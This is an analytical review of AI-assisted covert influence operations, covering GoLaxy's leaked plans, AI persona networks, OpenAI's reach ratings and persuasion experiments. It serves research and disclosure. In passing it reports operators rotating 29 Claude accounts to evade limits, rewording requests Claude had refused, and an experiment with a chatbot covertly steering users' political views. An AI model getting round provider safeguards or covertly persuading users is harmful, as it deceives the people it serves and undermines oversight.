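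Humans made other choices. They matched many of the accounts' banner images to their profile pictures and picked specific causes, including North Carolina's voter identification law and two Republican primaries, both of which the network's preferred candidates lost. Linvill and Warren thought the network was too elaborate for a lone enthusiast and its targets were odd for a foreign state. They considered a domestic campaign possible but could not identify the operator.

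The network received 5,584 likes and reposts in total, or about one for every 23 posts.

Evidence from later activity on X is less direct. The Insider reported on a network, first detected by Clemson and the security firm Alethea, that published a quarter of its posts at more than 200 words a minute. Nobody types that fast, though a person could reach that speed by pasting text. Alethea's *PromptPasta* cites accounts created in batches, reused profile pictures and a lack of original posts. These are good signs of coordination, but they would look the same if people were posting. Dolphin's notes about its instructions are stronger evidence that software posted without review.

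### What GoLaxy advertised and what it did

The most ambitious plans for automation come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt University researcher, received a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents in April 2025. He and his colleague Brett Benson later released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

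Much of the material is a sales pitch that GoLaxy seems to have prepared for senior leaders of the Academy, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. The pitch presents a system called GoPro that follows political events, identifies people to target, generates content for them, and distributes it through hundreds of fake accounts. A central dashboard would control the accounts, which would publish, comment and repost automatically. A separate plan called for at least 100 personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English, though only in ten scripted scenarios.

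Goldstein and Benson took the pitch as evidence of a working system. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), they called AI-driven propaganda "operational" but conceded that the documents contained no examples of the personas' conversations. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) said it was unclear whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

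Another reason for caution is that most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. GoLaxy's public platform later adopted DeepSeek's models. The company may therefore now have much better technology than the pitch describes, but a document from 2022 can't show whether that technology works.

There is somewhat better evidence that GoLaxy used ordinary fake accounts. According to the documents, it used them on Facebook to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies, and it pushed messages playing down opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. These are the company's own claims, though, and it has since denied running a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong. Doublethink Lab confidently attributed four social media accounts to GoLaxy, partly because GoLaxy engineers named in the documents had followed or befriended two of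 them. Those accounts make the denial harder to believe, but they do not show that GoLaxy ran hundreds of accounts that posted by themselves. Former American officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, reached a similar view after examining the leak, procurement records and Chinese company websites. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that produce and distribute comments, reposts and likes autonomously, but such systems seemed to be largely in testing in China. Most products still relied on human operators. Beijing Wisdom Star, for example, sells a "smart" commenting system whose three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

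GoLaxy's documents describe creating convincing accounts in large numbers as a bottleneck. The remedies they list include foreign phone numbers, disguised internet addresses and a rule of "one person, one device, one account cluster". Read literally, that rule means hiring more people as the network grows.

### IO Factory's simulated citizens

Olejnik and colleagues built a social media platform with no real people on it to test what a campaign run by AI agents might do. In the main runs of IO Factory, 1,000 AI operators tried to change the opinions of 10,000 simulated citizens. A language model acting as manager gave the operators private guidance, and each operator chose from the actions allowed in the current phase of the campaign. The ten phases ran from reconnaissance to evaluation.

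Each citizen had a score from 0 to 10 for an opinion such as trust in Russia. When a citizen encountered a post, a language model acting as judge rated it, and the software changed the citizen's score by

*Δ* = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*.

Here *p* is the judge's rating of how persuasive the post is, *τ* is the citizen's trust in its source, and *u* is a weight for that citizen. The factor *r* shrinks when the citizen sees the same post repeatedly, *λ* sets how quickly opinion moves on the topic, *d* is the direction, and *γ* is the judge's confidence.

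The researchers paired each run with a baseline run that had the same citizens but no operators. They defined "lift" as the average change in the run with operators minus the average change in the baseline, with change in the campaign's intended direction counted as positive. Over 13 pairs, lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.132 for support for eating insects. A separate campaign to reduce trust in public institutions had a lift of 0.336. All three results were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

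That significance means only that the simulated scores reliably moved further when the operators were present, which the formula should produce if the judge finds their posts relevant and persuasive. The size of the movement depends on numbers that the researchers set. For a given post, doubling *λ* doubles the change in a citizen's score, unless the score hits the end of the scale. There is no published value of *λ* for real people, and the researchers did not calibrate theirs against real changes of opinion.

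The operators also had an unusually easy job. One in eleven accounts was an operator, and about half of the citizens had some recorded interaction with one, whereas A2Z struggled to get more than a few reactions to a post. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

The IO Factory simulation is more informative about how people and models divided the work. Once people had set the targets and rules, models could take a campaign from planning to evaluation without anyone writing or approving its posts. But the simulation supplied the accounts, and the researchers left platform moderation for future work. IO Factory therefore did not test running accounts on a moderated platform, which GoLaxy found hardest.

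### The tasks that people kept

Several of the disclosed operations posted without a person acting on each item, including the Clemson network, LKM's sites and, as far as the evidence shows, the service that used Claude in 2025. In every disclosed operation, though, people still decided whom the campaign should help and set up the software.

Much of the remaining human work was maintenance. A program can post for weeks unattended, but these operations needed people to respond when a provider restricted their use of a model. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade usage limits and detection. When Claude refused requests from the Malaysian platform's operators, they negotiated milder wording and kept building. A2Z's operators had to find another model.

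In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found greater autonomy in the hackers' use of AI. Some of their AI agents searched for weaknesses and stole data from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal supervision. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Hacking may be easier to automate because software can test whether a stolen password works but has no comparable way to check whether a comment has changed a reader's mind.

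The most automated operations may also be the hardest to find. Linvill and Warren learned a lot about the operation they studied only because its accounts kept posting its instructions.

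## How many people the operations reached

Reach is the number of real people who saw an operation's content or passed it on. Outsiders can rarely count those people directly, so they look at followers, views, reactions such as likes and comments, and whether news outlets or public figures repeated the content.

Each of these measures can mislead. Followers may never see a particular post, and some may have followed the account when it posted about something else. "Focus Lens News", an X account in an operation that OpenAI called "Vague Focus", had 17,000 followers. OpenAI found that the account was created in November 2014 under a different name, posted for three days and then stopped until mid-2024. Accounts with that history have often been hijacked and repurposed. A view on X means only that the site displayed the post, so one person can produce several. Operators can also react to their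 own posts, as Sneer Review's staff did on TikTok.

Low figures are easier to interpret, because an operation has no reason to fake a small audience. OpenAI reported that tweets from STORM-2035, an Iranian operation with accounts posing as Latinos, typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. In another Iranian case, OpenAI found an X account that followed 895 others in January 2025 and had 157 followers.

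### The six steps of the Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published it in 2020. The scale looks at how many platforms the content appeared on and whether it spread beyond the community where it started, meaning a group of users who mostly follow and talk to one another. It has six steps:

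1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without leaving its community, or spreads to several communities on a single platform.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside the social platforms carry it.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

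An investigator can apply the scale while an operation is still running, without private data from the platforms. The scale does not measure how many people saw the content or whether anyone believed it. An article with forty readers on a regional news site can put an operation on step four, while a tweet with 150,000 views may leave it on step three. The rating records the furthest point that any of the content reached, so one success can determine it even if thousands of other posts fail.

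The scale is also poorly suited to measuring harassment, which may only need to reach the person it targets. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely under pressure from the "cyber special operations". OpenAI warned against taking these claims lightly, although three of the targeted X accounts were still active at the end of November 2025.

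### OpenAI's ratings

The table shows the ratings OpenAI gave to eight operations that it exposed in 2026.

| Operation | Rating | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs | 1 | Little or no visible engagement with most posts |
| International Burke Institute | Low end of 3 | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
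| Fish Food | Top of 3 | A tweet with over 150,000 views; about 1.4 million subscribers to Rybar's main Telegram channel |
| Trolling Stone | Low end of 4 | Some articles on Argentine news sites; single-digit engagement with typical Facebook posts |
| No Bell | Low end of 4 | Articles on African news sites; one Facebook Page with about 3,000 followers |
| Bogus Bylines | 4 for its articles, 2 for its comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets |
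| Dark Clark | 5 | Fact-checks, official denials and a response from a member of the European Parliament |

Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI had rated as high as five. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the five operations exposed in May 2024 scored above two. Six of the eight operations in the table scored three or more. This difference does not show that AI has become better at finding an audience, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and ChatGPT wrote very little of what the public read in the highest-rated operation.

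The ratings also depend on judgement. OpenAI gave the two Chinese campaigns a one because the activity was on a single platform, but it says in the same report that Data Center Bandwagon's content appeared on several, which on a strict reading would make it a two. OpenAI lowered its earlier rating for "Stop News" by one step after outside researchers corrected the facts behind it. A one-step difference therefore doesn't mean much on its own.

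A higher rating does not mean a larger audience. Trolling Stone's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its rating of four rests on a handful of articles in regional outlets. OpenAI could not establish how those outlets came to accept them. Fish Food almost certainly reached more people, but OpenAI rated it three because it did not see mainstream news outlets amplify the content. Fish Food's figures also need some care, because most of Rybar's subscribers had knowingly signed up to a pro-Russian channel rather than being drawn in by the covert part of the operation.

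The Burke Institute's official accounts had few subscribers, and the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the institute's posts reached few people. The audience figures of 10,000 to 20,000 come from Telegram channels run alongside the institute, only some of which ever mentioned it.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

Fish Food also provided the most useful comparison of how generated posts perform on different accounts. OpenAI traced six of the seven tweets in a batch from Fish Food's main user. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

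Dividing views by followers gives a rough way to compare them:

- For the most-seen tweet, 150,000 / 600,000 = 0.25 views per follower.
- For the least-seen tweet, 57 / 827 ≈ 0.07 views per follower.

The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. Follower count can explain most of that gap but not all, since the larger account also got about 3.6 times as many views per follower. At the smaller account's rate, the larger account's tweet would have had about 41,000 views. Reposts, X's recommendations, more active followers or a better tweet could explain the rest.

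OpenAI concluded that follower counts were more likely to have determined the number of views than "the AI nature of the content". This is a reasonable explanation of the difference between the six tweets, since ChatGPT wrote all of them. But AI authorship could still have raised or lowered the views of all six. If readers tend to scroll past machine-written text, for example, each tweet may have got fewer views than a human-written one would have on the same account. Measuring such an effect would require a comparison with human-written tweets.

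Six posts are also too few to isolate the effect of the accounts. The tweets had different wording, and whoever distributed them may have given the best one to the largest account. OpenAI took the follower counts on 26 January 2026, so they may not match the counts on the day each tweet appeared. An account's following also depends partly on how interesting its earlier posts were.

A proper test would randomly assign human-written and generated tweets on the same subject to the same accounts. Investigators might be able to do a rough version of this test with existing posts, because Fish Food's accounts sometimes published text that did not come from OpenAI's models, but another company's model might have written that text.

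It is still plausible that distribution matters more than who wrote the text. OpenAI saw signs of this outside politics too, in a Cambodian romance scam where targeted ads seemed to be a key driver of engagement.

### The Chinese unit's own count

Even an operation with many staff could reach few people. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement said their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments.

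Nobody outside the unit has verified this count, but it is more believable than most claims in operators' reports because it makes the unit look ineffective. The true success rate may have been even lower if some shares and comments came from the unit's own accounts. However, a cut-off of 300 is quite demanding, because it puts a post with 200 comments from real people in the same category as one that nobody saw.

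The posts that OpenAI could find from the campaign against Sanae Takaichi got few views or reactions. One YouTube channel had three versions of the same video, none with more than four views by 28 November 2025. The campaign's most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and its tweets typically got no reactions. OpenAI may have missed more successful posts, since platforms had already removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts.

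Those removals probably help explain the low figures, since an account that lasts a few days has little time to gain followers and its replacement starts with none. Spreading the work over so many platforms cannot have helped either. Each platform received about 250 posts on average, and many of the accounts posting there would have been unfamiliar to its users.

### A forged email in Peru

Dark Clark's rating of five depends heavily on a hoax that, by the operators' account, began with an email to schools in Peru. The hoax drew a response from a politician in Europe, and several people in between probably didn't know they were helping a Russian operation.

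The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools from a fake address that appeared to belong to the Regional Directorate of Education in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Some nationalists admire Bandera for leading a drive for Ukrainian independence around the time of the Second World War. Many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian school celebrating him would therefore insult many people in Poland, even if it seemed only slightly odd in Lima.

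The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event had taken place. The story then reached the Polish press. NPR reports that a Polish article prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI concluded that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" existing tensions between Ukrainians and Poles.

The public can check the later steps, because the Peruvian and Polish articles exist and the politician responded publicly. The evidence for the email is weaker, because NPR attributes it to internal reports by operators who have falsely taken credit before. They could have read about a genuine school event and claimed it as their own work. A copy of the email, or confirmation from a school that received it, would largely settle whether they sent it.

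If the operators did send the email, the hoax took them very little effort. They needed one convincing message, and a school, journalists in two countries and a politician did the rest for their own reasons. According to NPR, ChatGPT's role was to write up the hoax for the operators' superiors. The politician's response is also weak evidence of persuasion, since he is on the Polish far right and would have disliked Bandera without a Russian operation.

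OpenAI's cautious rating seems sensible because the episode's first step is uncertain, though one could argue for a six, since a school holding an event is a concrete action. The rating comes without an audience figure, so it is unclear whether the story reached thousands of people or millions.

Dark Clark would probably have scored at least a four even without the school hoax. Johnson describes a March 2026 report by Lupa Media on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Bolivia's government denied the fake claim about La Paz's water supply. Fact-checks and denials show that a claim had attracted attention, and they repeat it to people who had not heard it. But they only roughly indicate how many people originally saw the claim. A government may deny a rumour about the water supply early to stop it from spreading.

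### Graphika's nine cases

Most operations did not reach many people. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examined nine influence operations that used AI. It found that AI had helped them produce more content, faster, but the quality stayed low. Judging by public engagement figures, their ability to reach real users remained limited.

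Several of the nine operations seemed to reach few people beyond their own accounts and existing supporters. Operation Undercut, a Russia-aligned campaign, posted AI-generated cartoons and altered videos attacking Moldova's president before the country's parliamentary election in September 2025. The only engagement came from its own accounts and others that regularly amplified it. X accounts that probably belonged to Sneer Review argued both for and against China, apparently for different clients, and attracted no attention beyond artificial amplification. Doppelganger's copies of the *Washington Post* and Fox News websites attracted few people outside existing pro-Kremlin communities.

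Sadek and Fulde-Hardy attribute much of the failure to the content, which they found improbable and often laughable. Its flaws included poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and, in the Russian operation CopyCop, AI prompts left in the articles by mistake. Bad content probably didn't help, but it does not explain why Fish Food's tweets from the same batch got anywhere from 57 to over 150,000 views. Poor quality also predates the AI tools. Meta described Doppelganger's "crude ads and fake accounts" in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. AI may not be the main cause of that operation's weak reach, though it did not fix it.

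Shadow Play, one of the nine cases, does not fit the general finding well. This network of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting pro-China views had produced more than 4,500 video essays with AI-generated narration by 2023. Its channels accumulated 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Divided evenly among 4,500 videos, those views come to about 27,000 each, far more than most of the posts OpenAI has described received.

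Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. The operators may have bought views, but most people who watch a video do not comment on it, and viewers of a narrated essay about Chinese technology might watch passively. Only YouTube has the data to tell these explanations apart. The network at least shows that automatically produced videos can have very large view counts. On a smaller scale, a group of pro-India channels with fake celebrity voices also had rising view counts but few likes or comments.

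CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also cite a finding by VIGINUM, the French agency, that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if other people repeated its stories without sharing the original posts. In that case, counting reactions to the operation's own accounts would underestimate its reach, as it would for the school hoax in Peru.

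The nine cases may also be easier to catch than most. Researchers find operations through mistakes such as repeated headlines and leftover prompts, and an operation that makes fewer mistakes might get better engagement and escape notice. However, a post with millions of views is more likely to attract an investigator, which can bias the sample toward operations that reached more people. Graphika's study is good evidence that operations can produce a great deal of AI content without finding an audience, but it is weaker evidence about operations that nobody has found.

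### Did people and borrowed outlets make the difference?

OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations over two and a half years and concluded that those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts, Bot Mutiny reports. This doesn't establish that operations reach further when they rely more on people and less on generated posts.

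The ratings fit OpenAI's lesson, but they cannot show whether media placement increases reach, because the scale treats placement as a form of reach. Every operation in the table that got articles or stories into news outlets scored at least four, and none of the others scored above three. Within Bogus Bylines, the articles scored four and the comments scored two. Much of this pattern comes from the scale itself, because an operation reaches step four by appearing in mainstream media.

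Audience figures would be a fairer test, but OpenAI's evidence for placed articles is mainly the articles themselves. Johnson notes that Bogus Bylines' articles often drew few comments or social media reactions. Its almost 100 articles would have needed an average of about 1,500 views each to match the most-seen Fish Food tweet. Small and medium-sized outlets could have reached that average, but it is not obvious that they did. A reader may also spend several minutes on an article and less than a second on a tweet, so equal view counts would not mean equal attention.

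The evidence gives less support to the idea that human work explains why some operations reached more people. ChatGPT drafted the No Bell articles that OpenAI traced, and African news sites published them. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who generated long articles in Spanish that Latin American news sites published. OpenAI had not previously seen a Chinese actor plant long articles in mainstream media for that audience. People wrote the research on the Burke Institute's website, and the Chinese law enforcement effort employed hundreds of staff, but neither seems to have reached many people on Western platforms.

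The operations that reached the most people probably did so by using somebody else's audience, whether a person or AI wrote the text. No Bell and Bogus Bylines reached readers through news sites, and Fish Food used large existing accounts. People were useful when they helped an operation reach these audiences, for example by giving feedback on an article before it went to an editor, or by knowing which historical figure would cause trouble in Poland.

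Several other explanations could produce the same pattern. Better-funded operations can afford both more staff and more attempts, and the Breakout Scale rewards attempts because it records only the best result. If each attempt has a probability *q* of drawing a response from a public figure, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one response in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

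An operation with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Dark Clark tried forged documents, fake audio and a school hoax in several countries. It may have reached a politician more through persistence than through better methods.

An operation's reach also depends on its subject. Bogus Bylines offered articles about a war between the United States and Iran when editors had good reason to want them. The Bandera story drew on a decades-old dispute between Poles and Ukrainians. A campaign about electricity capacity auctions had less existing interest to draw on, though many Americans were already worried about their bills.

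Platforms also remove fake accounts faster than news sites remove articles. Meta banned No Bell's Facebook Pages, and X appears to have suspended accounts connected to Tech and Tariffs before OpenAI published its findings. An article can stay online for months, attracting readers and appearing in search results. The Daily Kos posts by one of the Iranian personas were still up after OpenAI exposed them. Staying online longer would give placed articles an advantage even if readers found them no more interesting than comments, and it also makes them easier for investigators to find and count.

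The cases do not show how automated posting would perform with an equally good audience. The reply network on X that Linvill and Warren traced drew few reactions, but its accounts had hardly any genuine followers, a difficulty that someone typing every reply by hand would also have faced.

Outlets could fill in part of the picture by publishing how many people read the planted articles.

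## Whether the content persuaded people

Persuasive effect is how much content changed the views or behaviour of the people who saw it. It can't be inferred from reach. A tweet with 150,000 views may change nobody's mind, whereas the email to Peruvian schools, if the operators really sent it, could have had an effect by convincing just one head teacher.

Hardly anyone has measured the persuasive effect of a disclosed influence operation, because doing so requires knowing what people would have thought without the content. View counts don't show this. AI providers seldom see the audience, and platforms know what people clicked on but not what they believe.

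The best attempt to measure persuasion concerns an operation from before generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and recorded which posts appeared in their feeds. The researchers roughly estimated that the Russian accounts potentially reached 32 million Americans. Yet respondents with more Russian posts in their feeds did not meaningfully change their policy views or choice of candidate. The estimated effect on the vote for Donald Trump was a fall of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

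The audience helps explain this. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Trump, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The study was observational and covered only Twitter. It also provides little evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted, because few of them saw much of the material.

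For operations that used generative models, the closest evidence comes from surveys in which researchers show people an operation's content, or an imitation of it, and then ask their opinions.

### DCWeekly before and after it adopted a model

DCWeekly posed as an American news site and had invented journalists. It belonged to a Russian-linked network that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023, and it helped spread more than a dozen fabricated stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. Between these stories, the site published a constant stream of other news, which made it look like a working outlet.

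Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its news almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from sources including Fox News and Russian state media. The switch was abrupt, so *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could compare the site before and after.

In some articles, the model left notes that revealed how it worked. According to one, the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government". Others included a score for the story's importance, so the model probably helped choose stories as well as rewrite them. Evidently nobody read those articles closely before publication, although a person had written the model's instructions.

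Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before. The researchers could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. For each article, they estimated the share *p<sub>i</sub>* devoted to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy,

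*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*,

which is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as an article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this measures how mixed each article was, since a site with one article on each of 28 separate topics would score zero. Better evidence of a change in subject matter comes from a classifier that scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned particular topics. The average score for guns went from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the increase remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

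To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published after. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

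With only 20 articles, the survey could have missed a small loss of persuasiveness. The comparison was still fairly demanding, because the older articles were written by established outlets rather than by the operators. The survey tested the site's general war coverage, so it does not show whether the invented stories, such as the one about the yachts, convinced anyone.

### What a person added to GPT-3's propaganda

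*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement of what a human in the loop adds. Its lead author also co-wrote the 2023 study predicting that people and models would work as teams. The experiment is dated, since it was run in December 2021 with GPT-3, but it separated the person's contribution from the model's unusually well.

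The researchers started with six short articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in total.

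The 8,221 American respondents each rated four of the six claims without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims.

A person could improve GPT-3's results in two ways. One was to read the 18 articles and discard the two that didn't make the intended claim. The other was to improve the prompt by stating the claim in plain English and correcting typos and grammatical errors in the example articles. The researchers also combined an improved prompt with picking the best of the three articles on each topic.

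| What respondents read | What a person did | Agreed with the claim | Gain over reading nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | Wrote the article | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| All of GPT-3's articles | Supplied an excerpt and examples | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3's articles that made the claim | Also discarded 2 of the 18 | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3's articles from the edited prompt | Stated the claim clearly and corrected the examples | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
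| The best GPT-3 article on each topic from the edited prompt | Also selected one article in three | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

With almost no human help, GPT-3's articles achieved about 83% of the real propaganda's effect. Discarding the two failed articles or editing the prompt added two to three points, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Editing the prompt and then choosing the best articles added about nine points, which raised the effect above that of the original propaganda.

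The nine-point figure probably overstates what a human selector could achieve. The researchers identified the best articles from the survey results themselves, whereas an operator would have to guess or pay for a survey. Some of those articles will also have scored highest by luck. When three articles are equally persuasive, the one with the highest measured score will exceed their average by about 0.85 standard errors. The experiment used at least 42 articles and each respondent read two, so an article had fewer than 400 readers on average and a standard error of about 2.5 points. Luck could therefore account for roughly two of the 6.3 points that selection added to the edited prompt.

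The person in this experiment was fluent in English, worked on the prompt and selected the articles. Many operators are not fluent in the language of their posts. The ChatGPT user in Pakistan who ordered comments in Argentine Spanish, for example, would have found it harder to notice that a text did not make the intended point. Nobody in the experiment rewrote GPT-3's articles, so the results do not measure the value of the line-by-line feedback that No Bell's manager gave.

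The test may have favoured GPT-3, because the researchers chose the main claim, built the prompt around it and then measured agreement with it. To check this, they also asked about credibility and style. Respondents rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly as the originals on both, although this was a low bar, since only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy.

### Does the human contribution still matter in 2026?

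Current models can write persuasive political text. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. But nobody seems to have repeated the GPT-3 experiment with a current model and the same human steps, so we can only infer how much those steps add today.

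Human help probably improves AI-written propaganda less than it did in 2021, when much of the gain came from compensating for GPT-3's weaknesses. Current models rarely stray from the claim they are prompted to argue. An operator can now also prompt in Russian and get fluent English, so having a native speaker correct the prompt helps less.

Selection may matter less too. The best of three drafts should be about 0.85 standard deviations more persuasive than the average draft, which is a very small gain if the drafts are all about equally good. An operator could easily generate twenty drafts, the best of which would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, but someone would have to identify it. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) cites earlier research in which models' predictions of what would persuade people often matched actual reactions poorly, though newer models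 may predict them better.

Operators also have a new reason to check the output. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from state-backed sources. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, removed most or all of the harmful content in 35.4% of its responses. An operator who posted these unread would publish weaker content than the client had ordered. In 2021 the human reader checked that a text still made the intended claim, though a second model could probably do much of that work now.

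### AI against expert persuaders

More recent experiments have mostly tested conversation. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

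Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did, professional canvassers by 6.9 points, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3 points. The debaters had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the model raised donations by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for the canvassers.

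The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. The debaters took a minute and a half to send a message of about 54 words, while AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

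These experiments compared AI alone with people alone. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders could not use AI-generated text, so the experiments did not test whether a mixed team would be more persuasive than either. The closest they came was the coaching, in which debaters studied what AI would have said at points in their own past conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

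Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In a conversation experiment, the researcher ensures that the argument takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the argument has to arise during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The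 other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

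The researchers explain the difference by separating receiving a message from accepting it. The covert chatbot did badly at both. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject.

Low exposure explains only part of the weak effect. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who actually received the message:

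0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert messages contained much less about basic income, with a median of 54 words in each relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users exposed to covert persuasion were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

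This experiment simulated a company steering its own users, which is a different threat from a network of fake accounts. The company had some advantages that an unknown account replying to a stranger on X lacks. Its chatbot had a month to earn users' trust and could tailor its arguments to what they were discussing.

### Why the results do not carry over to passing comments

Researchers measured the 21-point shift in people they had paid to take part, who spent several minutes on one subject. Someone scrolling past a comment may not finish the sentence, and the model can answer their objections only if the account writes back. The accounts in the network that Linvill and Warren traced never wrote back.

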